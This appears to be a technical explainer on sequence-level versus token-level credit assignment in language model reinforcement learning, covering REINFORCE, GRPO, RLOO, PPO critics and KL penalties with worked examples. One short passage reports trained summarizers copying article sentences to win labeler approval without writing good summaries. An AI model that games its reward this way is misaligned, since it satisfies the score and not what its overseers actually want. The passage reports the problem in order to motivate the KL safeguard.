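# Sequence-Level and Token-Level Credit Assignment in Language Model Training

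## How a language model learns from a score for a whole response

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each choice contributed to an outcome, and therefore how strongly training should reinforce it. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, often hundreds or thousands of them, but the person or program judging the answer usually gives a single score for the whole. Training has to turn that score into adjustments to all the token choices. Roughly speaking, "sequence-level" methods treat the answer as one unit and "token-level" methods treat its tokens separately. Researchers apply these labels to several different design decisions, though, so a single method can be sequence-level in one respect and token-level in another.

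A language model first learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of documents, and then learns to imitate example answers. The credit assignment problem doesn't arise in these stages because the text supplies the correct choice at every position, so every token has its own error to learn from. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model writes its own answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) makes the same distinction. It describes imitation as a per-token update, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

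### Tokens and the policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process until it draws a special end-of-text token. The response is everything the model writes after the prompt, up to that token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. Here the policy is the language model, written π<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training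 adjusts.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given its prefix. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. For long responses such products become too small to handle comfortably, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

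Here x is the prompt, y the response, T its length in tokens, y<sub>t</sub> the token at position t and y<sub><t</sub> the tokens before it. In the example the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. A training step that raises the log-probability of a response is a sum of small updates, one for each token, and each update makes its token more likely after its prefix. Even a method that treats the response as a single unit therefore gives every token some training signal.

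### Where the score comes from

Developers use three main sources of feedback. The first is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. People find comparing responses easier than scoring them. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

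Some methods train on the pairs directly. Others first use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and response. OpenAI built its 2022 model InstructGPT this way. The loss for one pair, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives it, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

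where r is the reward model, y<sub>w</sub> the preferred response, y<sub>l</sub> the other one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first response. Equal rewards mean a coin toss, and a gap of 1 means a probability of about 73%. Only differences enter the loss, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. InstructGPT's developers had to pick a zero point themselves, and shifted the rewards so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

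These scores are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of a held-out group with 69.6% accuracy.

The third source is a verifier, a program that checks a response, for example by comparing its final answer with a known one or running unit tests on code. Lambert traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, an open training recipe from late 2024, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with making the approach popular. A verifier doesn't have to estimate quality as a learned reward model does, but its score can reveal even less about which parts of a response are good or bad. If it checks only the final answer, a wrong solution scores 0 whether the first mistake is in its first line or its last.

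Reward models and verifiers of this kind thus produce a response-level reward: one number, available only once the response is complete.

### The goal: high reward without drifting too far

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so training a policy hard enough against it will produce responses that score well without being good. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization experiments, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers liked the results, possibly because some used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

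The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the probabilities of a reference model. The reference model is a frozen earlier copy, typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell(x,y), \qquad \ell(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term ℓ is called the log-ratio, because it is the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference model's. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name. With β at 0.05, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model loses about 0.15 of reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave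 several reasons for the term. It keeps some variety in what the policy writes, and it holds the policy in the region where the reward model's scores still mean something. In their style tasks it also did part of the work of defining the task, since labelers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

The right strength for the KL penalty depends on how far one trusts the reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but not runs with smaller ones. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiers, and that many training setups for reasoning now switch them off.

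### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for pursuing this goal, and most of the others are elaborations of it. The policy writes a response, and the response receives its reward. Training then compares that reward with the reward one would have expected. If the response did better than expected, the update makes it more likely, and if it did worse, less likely, in proportion to the difference. In symbols, the direction of the update is

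$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

J is the average reward that training is meant to raise, and ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. 𝔼 is the average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the current policy. In practice, it is estimated from a batch of samples.

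The term b(x) is the baseline, the expected reward. Suppose every response to an easy prompt gets a reward between 7 and 9. Without a baseline, every update makes the sampled response more likely, and a reward of 9 does so only slightly more than a 7. The better responses eventually dominate, but learning is slow and noisy. With a baseline of 8, the 9 becomes +1 and the 7 becomes −1. This difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an action did, or is expected to do, than the baseline.

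Subtracting the baseline does not bias the update, provided the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. Multiplying a response's probability by the gradient of its log-probability gives the gradient of the probability itself. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline multiplies this sum, so it changes the noise in the update but not its average.

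In the formula, a single advantage multiplies the whole sum, so every token receives the same one, called a broadcast advantage. If a strong response contains one clumsy sentence, the update reinforces that sentence as much as the rest. This error should average out over many samples, because responses with the sentence will score slightly lower on average than otherwise similar ones without it, but the need for so many samples makes learning slow. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which presented REINFORCE as a general class of algorithms, described the version for multi-step tasks as especially slow because it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times." This explains why people worry about broadcast credit, but the remark was based on preliminary simulations with networks of simple random units,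 which predate pretrained language models and don't show how much is lost today.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The literature uses two formal descriptions of the task. One is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action, and receives one reward, which ends the round. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) explain in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* that the name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, where a player learns only what the chosen arm pays. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the entire response is the action. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) put the number of possible actions at about 10<sup>94</sup> for a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. The learner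 tries only one of them in each round.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a chain of decisions in which each action leads to a new state and may bring a reward. In the token-level MDP, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the new state is the prefix with that token added. *VinePPO* (2024) points out that these transitions are fully known and deterministic, which is rarely true in robotics or games. In the standard setup, the response-level reward arrives with the last token, and earlier tokens receive nothing except, in many implementations, their share of the KL penalty. Most reinforcement learning on long tasks discounts later rewards, but RLHF almost never does. Lambert argues that discounting here would shrink the credit of earlier tokens for no good reason, though it may become relevant again for agents that make real sequences of decisions, such as tool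 calls.

The token-level MDP provides a way to describe whether a particular token raised the response's expected score. Adopting it doesn't necessarily change training, because the token-level and whole-response framings give the same update under some conditions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the two interchangeably.

### Three families of methods

REINFORCE-style methods sample responses from the current policy, compute one advantage for each response, and apply that advantage to every token in the response. They estimate the baseline from other rewards, often those of other responses to the same prompt, so they don't need an extra model for it.

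Methods based on proximal policy optimization (PPO) add a critic, a learned model that predicts the final reward from a prefix. With these predictions, each token can have its own advantage. PPO-style methods also reuse each batch of responses for several updates, and clip the ratio between new and old probabilities to keep any single batch from moving the policy too far.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling responses during training. The loss compares the log-probabilities of the two whole responses in a pair, each relative to its log-probability under the reference model, but it also implies a reward for each token.

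### How the two framings came together

Broadcasting one reward to a whole network predates language models. In the networks that Williams studied, every unit received the same scalar reward and used it to adjust its own weights. His "episodic" version, for tasks with many time steps and one reward at the end, has the same form as the update above, with the reward minus a baseline multiplied by a sum over time steps.

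The bandit framing entered text generation through machine translation, where it was attractive because a user can rate a translation far more quickly than a professional can write one. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a translation system using only scores for its own output, without showing it the correct translations. Kreutzer and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks a year later, using a running average of past scores as one of their baselines. When they adapted a French-to-English system to new kinds of text, it gained up to 5.89 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. They simulated the feedback from those references, so the result showed that a system could learn from one score per sentence but provided little evidence about feedback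 from real users.

Nguyen and colleagues defined the problem as a bandit with one rating per translation, then solved it as a word-by-word MDP with a critic. Their first critic estimated the value of every possible next word. It failed, partly because the reward came only when the translation was complete. A critic that predicted only the expected reward of the prefix worked better. It had fewer parameters to learn and was less prone to overestimate the value of words the system rarely chose.

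*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to a separate line of work, preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. The work most often cited as RLHF's starting point, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, trained agents on human comparisons of short stretches of behavior, including play in Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models in 2019, using PPO with a reward for the whole response and no discounting. Human judges preferred their model for continuing text in a given style, trained with 5,000 human comparisons, to the untuned model 86% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed with a cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing the policy with PPO.

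InstructGPT applied that recipe to general instructions in 2022, and its description mixes the bandit and token-level views. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the setup a "bandit environment" that presents a prompt, scores the response and ends the episode. But the training algorithm is PPO, with a value function (a critic) that starts from the reward model's weights and a KL penalty at each token. Current practice also mixes the two views. Lambert treats PPO with a critic as the standard example of the token-level view, and places group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek R1, closer to the bandit view. But many GRPO implementations give every token in a response the same advantage while applying the KL penalty token by token.

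## One action or many: when the two framings give the same update

The bandit framing treats the whole response as one action, while the token-level framing treats each token as a separate action. Both give the same basic REINFORCE update if the responses come from the current policy, the only reward arrives with the last token, and training does not discount that reward.

### Why the updates match

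The bandit version of REINFORCE multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability:

$$g_{\text{bandit}} = \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In the token-level MDP every token has its own term. The weight on that term is the return G<sub>t</sub>, which is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, minus the baseline:

$$g_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

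Here r<sub>k</sub> is the reward for token k, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, r<sub>T</sub> equals R(x,y) and every other r<sub>k</sub> is zero. Without discounting, γ is 1, so every token has the same return, R(x,y). The log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the bandit expression expands into the token-level one. The two are equal for every sampled response, and therefore also on average.

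In most reinforcement learning, the probability of a sequence of events depends on both the policy and how the environment reacts to each action. Lambert shows that the terms for these reactions drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. In language model training, the transitions are deterministic, so there are no such terms to remove.

The two framings give different updates when the token-level framing discounts rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would receive less than 1% of the reward that the last token receives. The bandit framing treats the whole response as one action, so every token receives the same reward.

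### Giving each token its own credit

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes credit assignment within long responses as an active research problem. The token-level framing at least gives an exact definition of how much a token contributed. Let V(s) be the expected final reward from a prefix s if the current policy writes the rest. The advantage of a token is the change in this expectation when the policy adds the token:

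$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the prefix before token t and s<sub>t+1</sub> the prefix after it. If the policy solves a problem 40% of the time from some prefix, and 70% of the time once it has written one more token, that token has an advantage of 0.3.

Once the response is complete, nothing remains uncertain and V is simply the reward. Adding up the advantages of all the tokens therefore cancels everything except the two ends:

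$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

The right-hand side is the broadcast advantage, with the prompt's expected reward as its baseline. Broadcast credit therefore multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of all the tokens' advantages, while exact credit multiplies it by that token's own advantage.

On average this makes no difference, because the other tokens' advantages cancel out. The advantages of earlier tokens are already fixed when the policy draws token t, so they act as a baseline. The advantages of later tokens average to zero whichever token the policy draws at t, because V already averages over everything that could follow. Only the token's own advantage multiplied by its gradient remains on average, and the other terms add noise that exact credit removes.

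### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is "Sure" or "Well", each with probability 1/2, and has no effect on what follows. The second is right or wrong, each with probability 1/2. The reward is 1 if the second token is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the baseline is 0.5 and the broadcast advantage is either +0.5 or −0.5.

The update acts on logits, the network's raw scores for tokens before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. When the policy draws a token of probability p, the gradient of that token's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −q with respect to the logit of another token of probability q. All the probabilities here are 1/2, so each gradient is +0.5 or −0.5. The table shows these gradients multiplied by the advantages. It leaves out the learning rate, which scales every entry equally.

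| Response | Broadcast: "Sure" logit | Broadcast: "right" logit | Exact: "Sure" logit | Exact: "right" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, right | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Sure, wrong | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Well, right | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Well, wrong | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

The "right" logit gains 0.25 every time, even after a wrong answer, because making "wrong" less likely makes "right" more likely. The "Sure" logit moves up in two of the four cases and down in the other two, so its average change is zero. Exact credit gives the first token an advantage of zero, because the chance of success is 0.5 whichever word the policy writes first. This removes the random movement of "Sure" and leaves the useful movement of "right" unchanged.

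The updates to "Sure" cancel across the four rows. The first row alone shows what people often mean when they say that broadcast credit "reinforces filler", which is that empty words in a good response get rewarded along with the rest. But a good response that opens with "Well" pushes "Sure" down by the same amount, and bad responses push in the opposite directions. The updates would cancel without the baseline too. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the two failures would have no effect, and the two successes would move "Sure" by +0.5 and −0.5.

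Now suppose that starting with "Sure" instead of "Well" raises the chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 0.6. The baseline is still 0.5. Under broadcast credit, each response still moves the "Sure" logit up or down by 0.25, but 60% of the movements are now upward, so the average is +0.05. Exact credit gives "Sure" an advantage of +0.1 and "Well" an advantage of −0.1, which moves the "Sure" logit by +0.05 every time. The policy also learns the helpful opening under broadcast credit, but more slowly because the updates are noisier. Over a batch of 100 responses, the broadcast updates add up to +5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. In the original version, where the opening was filler, they add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A policy can therefore drift toward a filler word by chance, but broadcast credit doesn't systematically push it there.

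In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes the related complaint that reinforcement learning also reinforces the wrong turns in a response that eventually succeeds. In the second version of the example, the token "Well" is such a wrong turn. It is reinforced whenever the response recovers and succeeds, but it appears more often in failures, and its logit falls by 0.05 on average. The complaint accurately describes individual updates and how wasteful they are, but it is wrong if it means that training will teach the model to take wrong turns.

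The second version also shows that exact credit can add noise at some tokens. After "Sure", the right answer has probability 0.6. Broadcast credit moves the "right" logit by +0.2 or +0.3, and exact credit moves it by +0.16 or +0.36. Both average +0.24, but the exact version spreads twice as widely. Exact credit removes far more noise than this from the first token, so the variances for the two tokens add up to about 0.062 with broadcast credit and 0.010 with exact credit. Lambert lists the exact advantage as the weight with the lowest variance possible in theory, which is slightly too strong.

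This arithmetic applies to the plain REINFORCE update. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested how closely real algorithms match it by training on random rewards, which in effect turn every token into filler and make the true average update exactly zero. As expected, the model's performance stayed flat under REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which uses the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. But PPO and GRPO could raise or lower reasoning performance considerably, so the cancellation doesn't reliably predict what those two methods do with features that don't affect the reward.

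### Noise and the length of the response

Treating a response as hundreds of actions need not make learning noisier than treating it as one. The AI researcher Eric Jang claimed that it does in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, while discussing why reinforcement learning for language models usually takes the single-action form, but he withdrew the claim on 19 May 2026. Jang (2026) works through two cases in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*.

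When the only reward comes at the end, the two estimators are identical, as derived above, so they have the same variance. When each token has its own reward, the single-action estimator multiplies every token's gradient by the sum of all the rewards, including those that came before the token. The token can't affect those earlier rewards, so including them usually just adds noise. The multi-step estimator uses only the rewards from the token onward, so it usually has lower variance.

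Jang originally remarked that variance grows quadratically with length. This can happen in either framing, because the update is a sum of T terms, and the variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of terms as well as the variance of each term. A response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 such pairs. If the terms all tend to err in the same direction, the variance grows with the square of the length.

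Quadratic growth in variance is the worst case. If the response in the two-token example has 100 independent filler choices instead of one, the covariances between their updates are all zero, so the total variance grows only in proportion to the number of choices. It still reaches 6.25, a standard deviation of 2.5, while the useful movement on the one token that decides the reward is 0.25. Broadcast credit over long responses can therefore be very noisy even when variance grows only linearly.

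Jang argues that laboratories train on one score per response because good rewards for individual tokens are hard to find. Whether an answer helped the user or a program passed its tests depends on the complete response, and rewards for single tokens are often misspecified. Jang expects that multi-step training would greatly reduce variance if there were a reliable way to score tokens.

### When one score can stand in for many

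Even if each token deserves some unknown reward of its own, giving every token except the last a reward of zero can still produce the right update on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a "trajectory policy gradient theorem", which states that a response-level reward is enough for an unbiased estimate of the update that the true token rewards would give. The theorem assumes that the response-level reward equals the sum of the true token rewards, each discounted if there is a discount, and that the responses come from the current policy.

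The proof uses the earlier rewards that Jang identified as noise. Suppose the true rewards for a three-token response are 2, −1 and 3, but only their total, 4, is available to the trainer. The rewards from each token onward add up to 4, 2 and 3. Applying the total to all three tokens therefore overstates the second token's return by 2 and the third's by 1, which are the sums of the rewards collected before those tokens. Those sums depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and don't change the average update.

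From this the paper concludes that GRPO, RLOO and similar methods have a "capability of token-level modeling", which it defines as having an unbiased estimate of the token-level gradient. This is a modest requirement, because an unbiased estimate can still need an impractical number of samples, as the 100 filler choices suggest. He and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which reduces the noise by replacing the single baseline with one for each prefix. In its ideal form this is the exact token advantage. They derive the baseline by treating the reward and the gradient as independent, so they call it near-optimal rather than optimal. They also conjecture that PPO would outperform GRPO and RLOO if its critic were good enough, which fits poorly with the paper's title.

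The first premise fails whenever the score leaves out something the developer cares about. If a verifier checks only the final answer, but the developer also wants sound reasoning at each step, the update is an unbiased estimate for the wrong goal. The paper proposes adding every available signal, including step-level checks, to the score for the response.

The second premise and the simplified formula to which the paper applies the theorem leave out parts of GRPO as people use it. GRPO often reuses responses from a slightly older policy, and it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. He and colleagues treat this division as roughly a change in the learning rate, but Lambert points out that it gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail.

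### Is the token-level description worth having?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that framing token generation as a Markov decision process (MDP) adds almost nothing for methods like GRPO. They say two assumptions together make the MDP "degenerate": the state is only the string of actions so far, and every token in a response receives the same credit. Under these assumptions, they argue, generating tokens is just a way of building one large action, and the problem is really a contextual bandit. An earlier abstract of the paper said more strongly that such an MDP "doesn't quite need the RL/GRPO apparatus."

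The paper then simplifies GRPO by dropping the KL penalty and assuming that the probability ratios stay within the clipping limits. The advantage is the same for every token in a response, so it moves outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one positive weight and all incorrect ones share one negative weight. The resulting objective resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, raising the probability of the correct ones and lowering that of the incorrect ones.

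Samineni and colleagues compared this simpler procedure, with equal weights for correct and incorrect responses, to GRPO. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, it came within 2 percentage points of GRPO on all six models tested. The gaps were larger on other tests. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 65.9% with the simpler method and 71.4% with GRPO. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500 problems, scored 49.4% with the simpler method and 34.0% with GRPO. These results support the view that the exact weights often matter little on easy problems, but they don't show that the two methods perform equally well in general.

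The paper also attributes the growth in response length during training to uniform credit. But the mechanism it describes depends on dividing each response's loss by the response's length, a choice separate from assigning credit uniformly.

Other researchers don't consider the structure degenerate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the MDP description of token generation exact. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an objective that weights whole responses by their reward. It shows that the gradient of this objective has the same form as the classical policy gradient, with R(y) − V(x) as the advantage of every token. Both arguments show that the MDP description is valid, but Samineni and colleagues could accept that and still call it unnecessary.

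A better reply is that the two assumptions have different effects. Using the prefix as the state does no harm, because some prefixes still lead to success more often than others. In the second version of the two-token example, the prefixes "Sure" and "Well" have values of 0.6 and 0.4. Only uniform credit ignores this difference, and it is a choice of estimator that the MDP doesn't require. PPO uses the same MDP but gives tokens different advantages. Whether that helps has to be tested, and it didn't help in the paper's own comparison, where PPO scored within half a point of GRPO on GSM8K with both of the larger models.

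The resemblance to supervised learning extends beyond language models, because the REINFORCE gradient is a weighted log-likelihood gradient on any task, including controlling a robot. REINFORCE differs from ordinary imitation in where its examples come from, and Samineni and colleagues attribute the value of these methods to sampling from the current policy and filtering by outcome.

### When the responses come from an older policy

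The two updates are exactly equal only if the policy that generates the responses is the same as the policy being trained. The two policies differ whenever training takes several steps on one batch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that the policies differ slightly even on the first step, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from the same parameters.

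The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by a probability ratio, the new probability divided by the old. The two framings apply this correction differently. If the response is one action, its ratio is the product of all its tokens' ratios. If each token is an action, the usual methods multiply each token's term by that token's ratio alone. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for what this leaves out, which is the combined ratio of all later tokens.

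Zheng and colleagues show that the token-level version is a first-order approximation to the whole-response one. Write each token's ratio as 1 + δ<sub>t</sub>, with δ<sub>t</sub> small. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

because the terms that multiply several δs together are smaller still. The gradient of the right-hand side, weighted by the reward, is the gradient of the token-level objective. If every token in a 100-token response has become 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.105 and the approximation 1.100. In a 1,000-token response, the same change per token gives 2.72 and 2.00. The approximation therefore needs the two policies to be closer together as responses grow longer. Trainers accept it because the full product varies so widely between responses that its gradient is usually too noisy to use.

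### What "token-level" can refer to

The labels "sequence-level" and "token-level" can describe at least five separate choices. One is how to apply the KL penalty, for which Lambert describes three conventions: RLOO adds up the penalties for all the tokens and subtracts the total from the response's reward, PPO subtracts each token's penalty from that token's reward, and GRPO usually leaves the reward alone and adds a separate penalty term to the loss. By He and colleagues' argument, the RLOO and PPO conventions give the same average update when samples are on-policy and there is no discounting, but the argument doesn't cover GRPO's separate term.

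| Choice | Whole-response version | Token-level version | Usual practice | When both give the same average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | One number for the response | A reward for each token or step | One number in both PPO and GRPO, apart from any KL penalty | On-policy samples, no discount, and token rewards that add up to the response's reward |
| Advantage | One value, broadcast to every token | A separate value for each token | PPO: separate values; GRPO: broadcast | On-policy samples and exact token advantages |
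| Probability ratio | One ratio for the response | Each token's own ratio | Each token's own ratio in both | All ratios equal 1; approximately if they stay close to 1 |
| Loss averaging | Average within each response, then across responses | Average over all tokens in the batch | GRPO: within each response first; PPO: varies | All responses have the same length |
| KL penalty | Total subtracted from the response's reward | Each penalty subtracted from its own token's reward | PPO: from each token's reward; GRPO: a separate per-token term in the loss | On-policy samples, no discount, and both versions inside the reward |

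## Advantage: comparing whole responses or valuing each token

The advantage of a token is the difference between two expected rewards:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t),\qquad V(s_t)=\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,Q(s_t,a)$$

Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) is the expected final reward if the policy writes token a<sub>t</sub> after the prefix s<sub>t</sub> and then finishes the response. V(s<sub>t</sub>), the value of the prefix, is the average of Q over the vocabulary, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) equals V(s<sub>t+1</sub>), so the advantage Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>) is the same as in the previous section.

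A token's advantage is its expected reward minus the average expected reward of the policy's choices at that point. Suppose three tokens can follow a prefix, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and expected rewards 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.52, so the advantages are −0.02, +0.28 and −0.42. The most likely token is barely penalized, even though its expected reward is 0.3 lower than the best token's. A token that the policy writes nearly every time has an advantage near zero, however essential it is, because its own expected reward makes up most of the average.

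The definition also assumes that the current policy writes the rest of the response, so the advantage can't be determined from the text alone. The first words of a clever proof have a low Q if the policy can't yet complete the proof, but the same words may have a large advantage later in training.

### Baselines from other responses

The simplest estimates skip the prefixes and compare finished responses. The policy writes G responses to the same prompt, with rewards R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>G</sub>. RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the others, while GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

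$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier accepts only the first. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Response | Reward | RLOO | Reward minus group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second, third and fourth (each) | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

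Both methods assign a response's advantage to all its tokens. This advantage compares the whole response with other complete answers the policy might have given, so it gives no information about individual lines.

*VinePPO* points out that GRPO's baseline is biased because it includes the reward of the response being evaluated, but the bias is mild. Lambert shows that subtracting the group mean gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is three quarters in the example. This makes the update smaller without changing its direction, so a higher learning rate would offset it.

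Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the divisor differs between prompts. If a prompt has 64 responses, the standard deviation of their rewards is 0.12 when one succeeds and 0.5 when 32 do. Relative to RLOO, GRPO therefore gives the first prompt about four times as much weight as the second. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but Lambert notes that the problems a policy rarely solves may be the most useful to learn from.

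If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero under either method, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Large groups make this less likely on very hard or very easy prompts.

### Is uniform credit a failure?

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) call GRPO's assignment of the same credit to every token in a response a "fundamental credit assignment failure." They attribute this to rewards that come only at the end of a response, but PPO can use the same rewards and still give tokens different credit, because it uses a different baseline for each prefix.

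Mishra and colleagues studied the directions in which GRPO moves the model. They trained Nemotron-4B, a language model from Nvidia, on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight responses. Every 50 steps they recorded each response's contribution to the gradient in selected layers and calculated the "effective rank" of these contributions, roughly the number of distinct directions that account for most of them. The effective rank stayed at about 2 for every group size. They conclude that extra responses refine the update but add few new directions.

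It is harder to say that uniform credit causes the low effective rank. The paper doesn't test a method with token-specific credit, and responses to the same grade-school problem resemble one another anyway, which the paper suggests is part of the explanation. It also points out that the advantages in a group sum to zero, but this alone doesn't limit eight different gradients to two directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups, so the low effective rank did not make the extra responses useless.

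The paper also argues that GRPO becomes increasingly biased on tasks with several turns and a reward at each turn. GRPO credits a late action with rewards that came before it, and subtracts the value of the original prompt instead of the value of the current state. These are errors in the estimated advantage, but both depend only on what happened before the action, so in on-policy training they add noise without changing the average update.

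### PPO's critic and generalized advantage estimation

PPO tries to remove that noise with a critic, usually a second copy of the language model with an output layer that returns one number per prefix. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's predictions and the actual outcomes. The critic needs a lot of memory, which *VinePPO* puts at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer.

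Turning the critic's predictions into advantages takes two steps. The first computes an error for every token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Here V̂ is the critic's prediction and r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at token t. Without a KL penalty, r<sub>t</sub> is zero until the last token, so δ<sub>t</sub> is the change in the prediction when the policy adds token t. No reward remains after the last token, so δ<sub>T</sub> is the actual reward minus the critic's final prediction.

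The second step, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the errors from each token onward and gives later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

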